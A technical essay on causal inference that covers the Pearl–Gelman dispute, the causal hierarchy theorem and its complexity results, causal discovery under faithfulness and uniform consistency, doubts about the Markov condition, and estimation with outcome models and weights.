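Suppose 80% of people with a degree have a particular skill, compared with 30% of people without a degree, and that skilled people earn $60,000 on average and unskilled people $40,000, whether or not they have a degree. Average salaries are then $56,000 with a degree and $46,000 without. If nothing confounds these relationships, the effect of a degree is $10,000, but an analyst who adjusted for skill would find no effect.

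The problem is also easy to solve with potential outcomes. Let Z(x) be a person's skill with education x, and Y(z) their salary with skill z. In the story, their salary with education x is then Y(Z(x)). If education is independent of all these potential outcomes taken together, comparing average salaries gives the effect. Pearl reported that nobody had attempted a solution, but he also said that potential-outcome researchers could solve the problem and that his own book did so in both notations. The lack of attempts therefore shows a lack of interest in such exercises more than a defect in the notation. Gelman made the same point, explaining that he and Pearl had different toy problems.

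Pearl has a point about identification, because some effects require a formula other than simple adjustment, and an analyst who never looks for one will miss them. Gelman also has a point about data, because in the experiment with four plots, randomisation takes care of identification before planting, but the researcher learns very little about the fertilizer from the results. The two still disagree about history. Gelman maintains that scientists could tell whether a drug cured an illness before Pearl's work, and Pearl answers that they did it by trial and error, without mathematical analysis.

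### Simpson's paradox as a misspecified model

The econometrician Aris Spanos defends frequentist statistics by arguing that Simpson's paradox is often a sign of a *misspecified* statistical model, one whose probabilistic assumptions don't fit the data. On this view, analysts should test those assumptions and repair the model before they consider causes.

This is good advice in some cases. Imagine a shop where higher prices reduce sales within any year, but both prices and sales rise over a decade as the town grows. A regression of sales on price alone shows a positive relationship. Its errors drift upward over time, which violates the assumption that they are independent and centered on zero in every year. A routine check of the errors would reveal the problem without any causal reasoning, and adding the year to the model would recover the negative relationship between price and sales.

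The advice doesn't help with the table of 1,000 people, which already gives the full distribution. A model with one recovery rate for the treated and one for the untreated is correctly specified, and so is a model with a separate rate for each combination of X and Z. Both would pass every test of their assumptions on independent patients, but they point to opposite effects. The choice between them depends on what Z is.

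## What has been proved about observing, intervening and counterfactuals

The table of 1,000 people fitted several graphs that implied different effects. But one table could be a special case, so it doesn't prove Pearl's general claim that probability cannot express causal knowledge. Since 2020, researchers in logic and computer science have proved theorems about parts of this dispute, some of which support Pearl and others his critics.

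### Three languages

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a formal language for each rung of Pearl's ladder. In all three, a sentence is an equation or inequality between probabilities, which one can add and multiply, or a combination of such sentences using "and", "or" and "not". The languages differ in which probabilities they allow:

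- Level 1 has only probabilities of what happens when nobody intervenes, such as P(Y = 1).
- Level 2 adds probabilities under an intervention, such as P(Y(1) = 1), or P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).
- Level 3 adds probabilities that combine several interventions, such as P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0), the share of people who would recover with a treatment but not without it.

A structural causal model gives a value to each of these probabilities, and so makes every sentence true or false. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level *collapses* to a lower one for a given model if every model of the same variables that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If level 2 collapsed to level 1, observational data would be enough to answer every question about interventions on those variables.

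### Small models that data cannot separate

The earlier pair of models, in which X and Y always agree in the observed data, shows that identical data can come from models that predict different effects of an intervention. In both models a fair coin U sets X, but Y = U in the first and Y = X in the second. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is therefore 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second.

The gap between interventions and counterfactuals takes one more coin. Let V be a fair coin that is independent of X, and suppose that either Y = V or Y = X xor V, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Read X as a treatment and Y = 1 as survival:

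| V | Without and with treatment, if Y = V | Without and with treatment, if Y = X xor V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies, dies | dies, survives |
| 1 | survives, survives | survives, dies |

In both models X and Y are independent, and half the patients survive whichever treatment an experimenter imposes. But if Y = V, the treatment makes no difference to anyone, whereas if Y = X xor V, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. The chance that changing X would have changed Y is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues use almost the same pair to ask whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. The answer is yes in one model and no in the other, and no experiment on X or Y could show which model is right.

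Another of their models has an effect without any association. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the treatment by choice | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Half the treated and half the untreated recover, so treatment and recovery are not associated in the data. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the only people the treatment would help are refusing it. Models like this one are excluded only if we assume faithfulness.

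### The causal hierarchy theorem

According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, in almost all structural causal models, no level collapses to a lower one. The theorem covers models without cycles that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. A finite list of numbers gives all the level 3 probabilities of such a model, so each list is a point in a space. "Almost all" means that the points where some level collapses have zero volume, or Lebesgue measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has probability zero of having a collapse.

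When a yes-or-no treatment X may affect a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as recovery, there are eight types of people. Each person either chooses the treatment or doesn't, and recovers always, never, only with the treatment or only without it. The shares of the eight types must sum to one, so seven numbers specify the model. The observational distribution gives three independent constraints on those numbers, and experiments that set X to 0 and to 1 give two more. Determining the model would take two further constraints, even with unlimited data of both kinds.

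Level 2 never collapses to level 1, because every model has a rival with the same observational distribution but different effects. One rival uses a card for each person, listing that person's values of all the variables. It draws a card at random and reads every variable from it, so no variable affects any other. For the table of 1,000 people, treatment then has no effect on recovery, as in the graph where recovery affects treatment. If the true model already has no effects between its variables, a different rival adds an effect that the data do not show, as with the patients who refused a treatment that would have helped them. The word "almost" is therefore needed only for level 3.

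A slight change to a model can alter its counterfactuals (level 3) without changing the result of any experiment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a minimal example, which can be illustrated with 100 patients who would all refuse a treatment if left to choose. Fifty of them would recover with or without it, and fifty would not recover either way. If ten patients from each group exchange their outcomes with treatment but keep their outcomes without it, fifty patients still recover if everyone is treated, and fifty if nobody is. But the treatment would now save ten patients and harm ten others, where before it affected nobody.

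The exchange requires two people whose outcomes differ under the same treatment. When Y = X, no such people exist, because everyone recovers with the treatment and nobody recovers without it, so level 3 collapses to level 2. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, such a collapse requires some group's recovery rate to be exactly 0% or 100%, which is why the models that collapse take up no volume.

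*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information is missing at level 1. For one family of models with n variables, a fixed number of bits can describe the answers to all observational questions, while the answers about interventions need a number of bits that grows in proportion to n². For comparison, a causal graph on n variables in a fixed order has n(n − 1)/2 possible arrows, or 190 when n is 20. This is a worst case, because the family was built to make the gap large. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a deterministic version of the problem, in which two models agree about an individual's history but disagree about what an intervention would do.

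### What "almost all" leaves open

Models with zero volume can still be common in practice, because real mechanisms are not drawn from a smooth distribution. When a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the treatment variable X is independent of whether a person would recover with or without the treatment, in neither case, only with it, or only without it. Specifying such a model takes four numbers instead of seven, so these models also have zero volume among all models, yet experimenters create them every day. The gap between levels 1 and 2 matters more to the dispute about probability, and it has no exceptions.

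The theorem is also about all the questions at a level taken together. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from it that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one, which is too strong if it means every question. For example, if everyone in a town already drinks fluoridated water, the rate of tooth decay under do(fluoridate the water) is the observed rate. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference with a graph, since the graph supplies the missing knowledge.

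Some level 3 questions also turn out to be within reach of experiments. In another of their examples, patients can choose between a human doctor and an AI physician. The table shows how many would survive with each:

| | Human doctor | AI physician |
|---|---|---|
| The 25% who would choose the human | 80% | 85% |
| The 75% who would choose the AI | 98.3% | 90% |
| Everyone | 93.75% | 88.75% |

A survey would favor the AI, because 90% of patients who chose it survive, compared with 80% of those who chose the human. But a randomised trial would favor the human. The best policy is to give each patient the physician they would *not* have chosen, in which case 95% survive.

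Bareinboim and colleagues treat the figures for each group as counterfactual because they combine a patient's own choice with the outcome of a different choice. But someone with both the survey and the trial can calculate them. With human doctors for everyone, 93.75% of patients survive. The patients who would choose a human anyway contribute 0.25 × 80 = 20 percentage points of this. The other 73.75 points must come from the remaining 75% of patients, so 98.3% of them would survive. The questions that cannot be answered concern both potential outcomes of the same person, as in the example with Y = X xor V.

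### Assumptions that no experiment can verify

Ibeling and Icard replace volume with a criterion closer to what data can establish. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests is sure to accept it in the long run when it is true, and always keeps the probability of accepting it below a fixed limit when it is false. "X and Y are dependent" is verifiable, but "the recovery rate is exactly 100%" is not, because no sample, however large, rules out a rate of 99.9999%. Mathematically, the verifiable hypotheses are the *open* sets of distributions, meaning that if such a hypothesis is true of one distribution, it is also true of all distributions close enough to it.

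They prove that the cases in which level 3 collapses to level 2 form a *meager* set, the topological counterpart of a set with zero volume. This set contains no open set except the empty one, so nobody could verify a collapse, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. Unlike the original theorem, this version covers infinitely many variables, as in a time series that never ends. It still holds when the researcher knows the order of the variables in time.

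Any assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactual probabilities from experiments is therefore unverifiable. Suppose a trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 60% without it. The drug may save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 40% and harm 30%. Assuming that the drug harms nobody implies that it saves 10%, but the trial cannot confirm that assumption.

Nobody can verify that a coin is exactly fair, but enough tosses can show that it is very nearly fair. In the trial, by contrast, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0% to 30%, and enrolling more patients would not narrow the range.

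### How hard causal reasoning is

Ibeling and Icard, who helped to prove the hierarchy theorem, also helped to prove a result that looks better for the other side. In *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) ask how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a list of statements about probabilities can all be true. This covers logical inference in general, because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false.

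Suppose someone accepts the trial's figures of 70% and 60% but says that the drug saves only 5% of patients. Let a be the share of patients who recover either way, h the share who recover only with the drug, and k the share who recover only without it. The three statements become

a + h = 0.70, a + k = 0.60, h = 0.05.

So a = 0.65 and k = −0.05. A share cannot be negative, so the statements contradict each other. The problem no longer contains the do-operator or potential outcomes, only ordinary probabilities.

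Mossé and colleagues show that this translation always works. Because the number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables and interventions, they describe only the interventions that appear in the statements. They also prove that if the statements can all be true, they are true in some model with no more types than the statements have symbols. A program can then guess a short list of types and quickly check that they all respect a single causal order. If the statements contain only sums of probabilities, both the causal and the purely probabilistic problem are NP-complete, which makes them as hard as deciding whether a formula of true-or-false logic can be true. If the statements contain products or conditional probabilities, both problems are ∃ℝ-complete, which makes them as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real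 numbers.

Later work changed part of this picture. Mossé and colleagues had no summation sign, so adding up over 20 yes-or-no variables meant writing out 1,048,576 terms. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, allow the sign Σ, which makes the statements much shorter. Combining their results with earlier ones gives the following classes:

| Allowed in the statements | Observing | Intervening | Counterfactuals |
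|---|---|---|---|
| Sums written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Products as well | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Σ but no products | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Σ and products | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

In the third row, the problem gets harder at each level if the three classes are different, as most researchers believe. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, while for problems in NEXP even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The problems in the last row are harder still, but again equally hard at all three levels. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) therefore distinguishes the hierarchy's depth (its three levels) from its breadth (the operations a language allows).

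The adjustment formula, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), contains a summation sign and products, so it belongs in the last row. So for the formulas that causal analysts write, counterfactual reasoning is no harder in the worst case than reasoning about observations.

Although reasoning in the two languages is equally difficult, Mossé and colleagues also prove that the causal language is strictly more expressive, since even a complete list of the true observational statements leaves some causal statements undecided. Their translation preserves whether statements can be true together, but not their meaning. It also relies on causal rules, because the program has to reject any list in which X affects Y for some types and Y affects X for others.

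### Probability spaces with causal kernels

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) adds causal information directly to the standard axioms of probability, without equations or graphs. An ordinary probability space consists of a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events, and a probability distribution P over those events. A *causal space* adds a *causal kernel* for each set of variables. The kernel K_S gives the probability distribution of the whole system after someone sets the variables in S to given values.

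Two axioms restrict the kernels. Intervening on no variables leaves P unchanged, and a variable that someone sets takes the value they chose. The models with Y = U and Y = X have the same distribution P, but when X is set to 1, the kernel for X gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second. One calculates these probabilities from the equations in a structural model, but *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) explains that they are the starting point in a causal space.

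This makes causal spaces more flexible than acyclic graphs. If two shops match each other's prices, a change by either owner changes both prices. A causal space can describe this with one kernel per shop, but an acyclic model has to split the prices up by date. But the axioms of causal spaces barely constrain how different interventions are related. A graph can generate the results of thousands of interventions because it assumes that each intervention changes only its target. The axioms don't include this assumption, so it has to be added separately.

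Causal spaces also cover interventions (level 2) but not counterfactuals (level 3). The models Y = V and Y = X xor V have the same P and the same kernels, so they are the same causal space, even though their counterfactuals differ. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) extends the framework to counterfactuals.

### Why probability over a larger space can still express causes

Park and colleagues describe causality as an extension of probability theory. Each of their kernels is a family of ordinary probability distributions, although Pearl could point out that P does not determine the kernels. All three levels of the hierarchy can also be defined using probability distributions. Ibeling and Icard define level 3 as a single joint distribution over the values that every variable would take under every intervention. Level 2 consists of the marginals of this distribution, one for each intervention, and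 level 1 is the marginal for the "empty" intervention, which leaves every variable alone. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) obtains counterfactual distributions by passing the distribution of the unobserved terms through the model's functions. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) expresses the hierarchy in terms of the marginal and joint distributions of potential outcomes.

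Seen this way, the hierarchy theorem is an example of the familiar fact that marginals generally do not determine a joint distribution. If half the households in a street have a cat and half have a dog, anything from none to half of them may have both. Probability can still express the proportion that have both, even though the two separate proportions do not determine it.

The observational distribution never answers every question about interventions, however much data one collects. This theorem does not extend to larger distributions, such as the two-world model in the aspirin example, because they assign different probabilities to models that observational data cannot tell apart.

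Not every distribution over the larger space describes a causal model, though. It has to give probability zero to X = 0 when someone sets X to 1, and people who would have taken a treatment anyway must have the same outcome when someone gives it to them. If the model has no cycles, it also has to satisfy the following rule, where X(1) and X(0) are the values X would take if someone set Y to 1 or to 0:

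if P(Y(1) ≠ Y(0)) > 0, then P(X(1) ≠ X(0)) = 0.

In words, the rule is that if X affects Y for anyone, Y does not affect X for anyone. The rule is written entirely in probabilities, but it does not follow from the axioms of probability. Those axioms hold whatever the variables mean, so someone has to add the rule based on what X and Y stand for.

The theorems also do not establish whether the joint distribution at level 3 describes anything real. Experiments reveal only its marginals, so Dawid could accept every theorem and still doubt that structural models give trustworthy answers about counterfactuals.

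## Where the graph comes from and how far data can test it

Every formula in Pearl's framework depends on the graph it starts from. Greenland relies on the graph even more, because he wants it to give the probability model a physical justification. That justification helps only if researchers have better reasons to believe the graph than the probability model.

Those reasons can come from knowledge of the subject, the order of events or the design of an experiment. Since the early 1990s, causal discovery from data has been another possible source. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and separately Pearl and Thomas Verma, developed methods that test for independences and keep the graphs that match the results. A graph found this way might be correct, but it can't supply the justification Greenland wants, because the tests already assume a probability model, usually that the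 cases are independent draws from one distribution.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply exactly the same independences. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes:

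| Arrows | Graphs | Classes | Independences implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | All three variables are independent. |
| One | 6 | 3 | The unconnected variable is independent of the other two. |
| Two, without a collider | 9 | 3 | The outer variables are independent given the middle one. |
| Two, meeting at a collider | 3 | 3 | The outer variables are independent, but not given the middle one. |
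| Three | 6 | 1 | None. |

Tests of independence can at best identify a graph's class. Only four of the 25 graphs, the one without arrows and the three colliders, are alone in their class.

A collider can also reveal the direction of a further arrow. In the earlier example, a flat battery or an empty tank stops a car from starting, which makes the driver late. Suppose other faults can stop the car too. The battery and the tank are then independent of each other, and both are independent of lateness given whether the car starts. If lateness stopped the car from starting, lateness would be independent of the battery and the tank, but would become dependent on them given whether the car starts. No other graph of these four variables implies the same independences as the true one. Someone who knew nothing about cars could therefore work out the direction of every arrow, provided the data contain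 no accidental independences and no common cause is missing.

### What time order adds

If we know that X comes first, then Z, then Y, only eight of the 25 graphs remain, and no two of them are equivalent. With any number of variables in a known order, we can build a graph by taking each variable in turn and choosing as its parents the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of all the other earlier ones. This graph is minimal, meaning that removing any arrow would imply an independence that does not hold.

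This graph is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability. But suppose a factory always switches two machines on and off together. Once we know whether one machine is running, checking the other doesn't help us predict the factory's output. Either machine could be the parent of output, and we can't tell which from the data.

The minimal graph can also miss an effect that leaves the probabilities unchanged, such as a treatment that saves half the patients and kills the other half. Hidden common causes are a more frequent problem. If nobody had recorded the temperature, this procedure would draw an arrow from ice cream sales in the afternoon to violent crime in the evening.

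Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, examine what we can infer when there may be hidden common causes. Suppose a treatment X comes before an outcome Y, and a hidden variable U comes before both. Eight graphs are possible. Five make X and Y dependent, but one of these has no arrow from X to Y, so dependence doesn't tell us whether X affects Y. The other three make X and Y independent, and none has an arrow from X to Y. So if we assume faithfulness and find that X and Y are independent, we can conclude that X does not affect Y.

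A third measured variable can allow us to establish an effect. Suppose X, Z and Y occur in that order, every pair is dependent, and the only independence is between X and Y given Z. If a hidden U affected both Z and Y, then Z would be a collider on the path X → Z ← U → Y, and conditioning on Z would make X and Y dependent. They are independent given Z, so there is no such U, and Z must affect Y.

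### An effect that nearly cancels out

These inferences all require faithfulness, which rules out accidental independences. Consider the following model, in which X and the unobserved terms U_Z and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with variance 1:

Z = 2X + U_Z,  Y = 3Z − 5.95X + U_Y.

Raising X by one unit raises Y by 2 × 3 = 6 through Z and lowers it by 5.95 directly, so the total effect is 0.05. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

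Y = 0.05X + 3U_Z + U_Y.

The last two terms have a combined variance of 10. With 1,000 cases, the estimated total effect therefore has a standard error of about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, twice the size of the effect. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the dependence between X and Y only about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 31,000 cases.

With 1,000 cases, researchers would therefore usually conclude that X and Y are independent. They would also find that both variables depend on Z and that X and Y are dependent given Z. The only graph with this pattern is X → Z ← Y. In that graph Z has no effect on Y, but raising Z by one unit actually raises Y by three.

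If the researchers know the time order, they can solve this problem by regressing Y on X and Z together, which gives a coefficient for X of about −5.95 with a standard error of about 0.07. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) make the same point about a similar graph in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. When the order is known and no variables are hidden, researchers only have to test whether each arrow's coefficient is zero, so they don't need to assume faithfulness.

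If the direct effect were −6, the two effects would cancel exactly and the distribution would be unfaithful. The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from a smooth distribution. The weakness, as with the causal hierarchy theorem, is that real mechanisms are not random draws. A good thermostat, for example, is designed to produce a cancellation. It turns up the heating on cold days just enough to keep the house at 20 degrees, so the indoor temperature is almost independent of the weather, even though cold weather would cool the house if the heating stayed fixed.

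Robins and colleagues report that there are 18,300 patterns of independence among four variables, and that acyclic graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. But they point out that many statisticians rely on faithfulness without mentioning it. Anyone who drops a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is close to zero is inferring from an apparent independence that it has no effect.

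### What a large sample can guarantee

The example with −5.95 satisfies faithfulness, and a large enough sample would reveal the dependence, but nobody knows in advance how large the sample has to be. A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for every distribution that the assumptions allow, its chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if, for any chosen effect size, one can name a single sample size that keeps the chance of error low for all allowed distributions with effects above that size.

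Robins and colleagues prove that when a hidden common cause is possible, faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y, but no uniformly consistent ones. In one of their examples, X is smoking, Y is later disease and U stands for all their common causes. Suppose every variable is scaled to have variance 1, and the effects are 0.72 for X on Y, 0.9 for U on X and −0.8 for U on Y. The correlation between X and Y is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but allows effects of X arbitrarily close to 0.72. If the effect is 0.73, the correlation is 0.01, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 78,000 cases. If the effect is 0.721, it takes about 7.8 million.

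At any sample size, some faithful distribution with a large effect will look like independence, so no valid confidence interval for the effect narrows to the true value as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues prove similar results for graphs like that of the car, with no hidden variables but an unknown time order. Two of Robins's coauthors, Scheines and Spirtes, had helped develop the search methods criticized in the paper. Another, Larry Wasserman, is harsher in his lecture notes on causal inference, where he calls the large-sample theory behind these methods "Panglossian asymptotics" and says causal discovery is impossible.

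Randomising X makes uniformly consistent tests possible again because it removes the arrow from U to X. Measuring all the common causes also works if the time order is known and those variables take only a few values. If they are continuous or take very many values, uniform consistency is lost unless one assumes, for example, that the outcome varies smoothly with them. Pearl's adjustment formula has the same limitation, even when the graph is correct.

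Another remedy is to assume more than faithfulness. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2012) consider linear models with normally distributed variables and no hidden common causes. *Strong faithfulness* requires every partial correlation to exceed some fixed number λ in size, unless the graph implies that it is zero. (A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are associated after linear adjustment for others.) In the example with −5.95, the correlation between X and Y is 0.016, so strong faithfulness with λ = 0.02 excludes that example. Zhang and Spirtes prove that the usual search methods are uniformly consistent under this assumption. They also propose a weaker assumption, that a small partial correlation always means a small direct effect. It permits weak arrows, but researchers must accept "no conclusion" more often.

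### How common near-violations are

Uhler and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often strong faithfulness fails. They generated random graphs of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. The table also gives the sample size at which a correlation of λ is about as large as its standard error.

| λ | Sample size | Share of models that violate strong faithfulness |
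|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | About 70% |

Most of these models therefore contain at least one dependence that is hard to detect even with a million cases. The proportion rises with the number of variables and arrows. It falls only slightly if one counts only the partial correlations between directly connected variables that the PC algorithm, a standard search method, might test.

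Some of these violations come from weak arrows, which researchers could miss without much loss. Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations without small coefficients. Violations became much rarer in graphs where only one path connects any two variables, because effects cannot cancel there, but the change made little difference in dense graphs, where strong effects along different paths can offset one another. The exact percentages also depend on drawing coefficients uniformly, which is convenient but may not reflect real systems.

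In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) respond to the result of Robins and colleagues with another assumption, this one about triangles of connected variables. Uhler and colleagues describe it as less restrictive than strong faithfulness, but it leaves some cases undecided.

### How probable is it that nothing is hidden?

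A Bayesian may object that uniform consistency gives too much weight to the worst case, because a sensible prior will give near-cancellations little probability if they are rare. Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, reply that the outcome depends on how the probability that X and Y have no hidden common cause compares with the sample size.

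For example, suppose a study of 10,000 people finds a correlation of exactly zero between X and Y, with a standard error of 0.01. Before the study, X was as likely as not to affect Y, whether or not the two share a hidden common cause. If there is neither an effect nor a common cause, the true correlation is zero. Otherwise, assume it is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The result is then about 40 times as probable with neither an effect nor a common cause as with either or both.

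An analyst who thought there was a 50% chance of no common cause will now be 95% sure that X has no effect. An analyst who put that chance at one in a thousand will be only 51% sure, and would need a sample of about two billion people to reach 95%.

Robins and Wasserman think the more skeptical analyst is closer to what professionals in epidemiology, economics and social science believe. The world contains so many possible common causes that it would be surprising if none of them affected both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a fairly large association is not enough to establish an effect without knowledge of the subject.

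Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, defends the search for causal graphs as a form of estimation, to which the usual statistical standards apply. He notes that requiring uniform consistency sometimes rules out every estimator, and that Bayesians require less. He also asks those who want researchers to start from a known graph how researchers are supposed to find it. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs, far too many to consider one by one.

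The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Robins and colleagues, who include people from both sides, say that the choice of prior depends on knowledge of the subject. Search is most useful where researchers can follow it up with experiments, as in a laboratory that can switch genes off, because a wrong arrow then leads to one failed experiment. It is much riskier as the only basis for a medical recommendation.

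The statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys criticized search more broadly in the 1990s. They called the claims for it premature and argued that its theorems, which concern exact probabilities, have no bearing on samples of realistic size. The later work on uniform consistency supports much of this criticism, but ordinary samples can be enough to find the correct class of graphs when the dependences are strong and no variables are hidden.

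Greenland's program faces a related difficulty. Time order and randomisation give researchers good reasons, independent of the data, to leave out particular arrows. But in an observational study, researchers must also assume they have measured every important common cause. That requires the same kind of knowledge that Greenland demands for exchangeability, so in this respect the graph is no better founded than the probability model, although it makes the missing knowledge easier to see.

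### Direction from the shape of a distribution

Some search methods do not assume faithfulness. Glymour reports that when all relationships are linear, the error terms are not normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes, the data can identify a single graph, even if some effects cancel exactly.

Suppose X and U are independent coin tosses, each worth −1 or 1, and Y = X + U. Subtracting X from Y leaves U, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves an error of X − Y/2. This error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, but −1 or 1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. A linear model with an independent error therefore works only in the direction from X to Y. If X and U were normally distributed, it would work equally well in both directions.

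This doesn't contradict the theorem that observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. A nonlinear model in which Y causes X fits the same data, and only the assumption of linearity rules it out.

### Doubts about the Markov condition

All of this also relies on the causal Markov condition, the assumption that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. Nancy Cartwright doubts that this is true of causes that work only some of the time. In one of her examples, a factory uses a process that succeeds 80% of the time. Whenever it succeeds, it produces both a useful chemical and a pollutant. Given that the factory uses the process, each substance appears with probability 0.8. If they were independent, they would appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the actual probability is 0.8.

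Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the condition by connecting it to intervention. If two variables have separate mechanisms, an intervention should be able to disrupt one without affecting the other, and they argue that such variables are independent given their causes. The chemical and the pollutant don't have separate mechanisms. Adding a variable for whether the process succeeded restores the condition, since the two substances are independent given that variable. Cartwright replies that if the process is irreducibly random, there may be no separate event of succeeding that comes before the two products. Hausman and Woodward's answer works for most studies, where researchers can describe a mechanism in more detail. But an analyst who uses a coarse description will find a dependence that the graph can't explain, and may wrongly attribute it to a hidden common cause.

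The statistician Odd Aalen and colleagues raise a more practical problem. Causes usually act continuously, but researchers take measurements at intervals, and a graph of the measurements may not resemble the mechanism. Suppose a drug's dose varies at random from day to day. Each dose changes a hormone the next day, and the hormone changes a symptom the day after that. Researchers who measure all three every second day will find that the dose predicts the symptom two days later. But they will find no connection between the hormone and either the dose or the symptom, because the hormone levels that link the measured doses to the measured symptoms occur on the days they skip. They will draw an arrow from the drug straight to the symptom. Their graph will correctly predict the drug's effect on the symptom, but it would lead them to dismiss a treatment that acts on the hormone. Aalen and colleagues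 recommend modeling time explicitly and testing whether the immediate change in one process depends on the past of another.

Quantum physics provides the clearest violation of the usual conditions. Suppose two people in separate rooms each see the result of a different coin toss and have to answer yes or no. They win if their answers match, except when both coins land heads, when they win if their answers differ. They can agree on any plan beforehand, and that plan is a common cause of their answers. If neither room influences the other, the Markov condition implies that they can win at most 75% of the time on average. By measuring pairs of entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time. Adding an arrow between the rooms would preserve the Markov condition, but the influence would have to travel faster than light. It would also have to cancel out so exactly that nobody could use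 it to send a message, which would violate faithfulness.

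## What remains of statistical inference once the graph is given

If a causal graph is correct and shows that an effect is identified, anyone who knew the observational distribution exactly could calculate the effect. Researchers have only a sample from that distribution, and approximating the effect from the sample is a separate task called *estimation*. The primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* puts identification before any statistical analysis, because identification concerns whether researchers can learn the effect at all. Estimation usually needs further assumptions, and Zivich (2026) describes this as a gap between the two tasks in *Towards a Unified Framework for Statistical and Mathematical Modeling*.

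The adjustment formula can be valid but impossible to compute separately for each group of patients. Twenty yes-or-no confounders divide patients into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups, or *strata*, and the formula uses the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients in every one. A study of 10,000 patients leaves at least 99% of the strata empty. If the confounders were independent and evenly split, only about 48 pairs of patients would share a stratum. If half the patients got the treatment, about 24 of those pairs would consist of one treated and one untreated patient. Real confounders are correlated, so more patients would match, but most strata would still be empty.

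To go further, researchers have to assume something about how the strata resemble one another. The graph doesn't help with this, because an arrow from age to recovery is compatible with any relationship between the two, linear or curved.

### Outcome models, weights and doubly robust estimators

One solution is an *outcome model*. Let m(x, z) be the probability of recovery for someone with treatment x and confounders z. Researchers fit a model of this function, use it to predict every patient's recovery under treatment x, whichever treatment the patient actually got, and average the predictions:

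μ̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ m̂(x, zᵢ).

With a binary treatment and twenty binary confounders, a simple logistic regression has 22 unknown numbers, compared with 2,097,152 if every combination of treatment and confounders had its own recovery rate. Using the regression requires researchers to assume that the true probabilities are among those it allows.

Researchers can have the right graph and still get the wrong estimate if they model a confounder incorrectly. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and 50% of patients recover at age 40, 80% at 60 and 50% at 80. Doctors prefer to treat 60-year-olds, who make up 60% of the treated and 20% of the untreated. In both groups, the other patients are evenly split between ages 40 and 80. Then 68% of the treated recover, compared with 56% of the untreated. Age is the only confounder, and the researchers adjust for it, but they assume that recovery changes linearly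 with age. The best-fitting line is flat, because recovery rises and then falls by the same amount, so the adjustment changes nothing. The researchers wrongly conclude that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

*Weighting* models the treatment instead of the outcome. Let e(z) be the propensity score, the probability of treatment for someone with confounders z. Each treated patient then counts as 1/e(z) people:

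μ̂(1) = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / ê(zᵢ).

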